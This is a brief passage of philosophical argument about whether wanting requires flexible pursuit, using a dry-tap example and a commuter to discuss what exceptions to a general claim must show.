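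Exceptions also need evidence. A three-legged dog doesn't refute the claim that dogs have four legs, but a vet who examines it expects to find a scar or a birth defect. Likewise, somebody who says that the woman at the dry tap wants to wash should be able to point to her tears and her constant thoughts of washing, and should expect to find some reason why she can't walk to the kitchen. If nobody can find one, calling her an exception doesn't explain why she stays where she is.

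However, one real exception makes the flexibility requirement false. A philosopher who accepts the commuter as an exception has therefore given up the requirement and kept only the weaker claim that wanting usually comes with flexibility.
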